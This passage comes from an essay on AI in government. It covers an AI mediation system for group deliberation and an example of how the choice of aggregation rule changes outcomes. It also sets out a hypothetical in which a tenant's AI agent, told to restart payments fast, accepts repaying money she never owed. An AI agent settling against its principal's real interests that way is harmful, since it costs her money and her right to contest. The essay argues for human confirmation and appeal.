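Finally, a representative sample of 200 people used the machine in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no experts and no stage for establishing facts, and the machine doesn't check whether what people write is true. If everyone in a group believed that most claimants were cheats, it could write them an eloquent statement based on that belief.

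*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, explains where its designers' choices come in. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. The rule for combining preferences matters too. Suppose four taxpayers and one claimant rate two statements out of ten:

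| Statement | Each taxpayer | Claimant | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover money faster and write clearer letters | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Keep paying until a caseworker has spoken to the tenant | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6 |

A system that maximises the average picks the first statement, and one that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Either statement could truthfully be called common ground. Somebody other than the housing office should therefore choose the selection rule, and the office should publish it before anyone writes an opinion.

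The participants could at least reject a bad statement, which people who respond to a government consultation normally can't do. The housing office could adopt this step by sending its draft summary to a random sample of respondents, asking what the summary left out, and publishing their criticisms with the final version.

### When two agents settle a case

Loosemore warned that adding friction to keep agents out would start an arms race between the state and its citizens. But the two sides' agents might also settle cases very quickly. The housing agent asks about the £400 at nine in the morning, and the tenant's agent sends the bank statement. The housing agent offers to restore her benefit if she repays £20 a month. Her agent has instructions to get the payments restarted as soon as possible, so it accepts, and the case is closed by five past nine even though she never owed the money.

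She may also have a weaker agent than the office does. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents cost money, and the office can probably afford a better one than she can.

No admission or settlement should bind her until she has read it in plain language and confirmed it herself. She should be able to get a full record of the exchange, including any evidence that either agent ignored, and take it to an official who can read her sister's letter and reverse the result. If she prefers to phone or write her own letter, she shouldn't have to wait longer for her money.

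Even a perfect agent acting for a citizen could argue only about her case. The government's housing agent has been instructed to maximise recovered overpayments, and it can't agree to stop, however many other agents complain. The citizen must still be able to find out who approved that instruction and get an answer from a person with the authority to change it.
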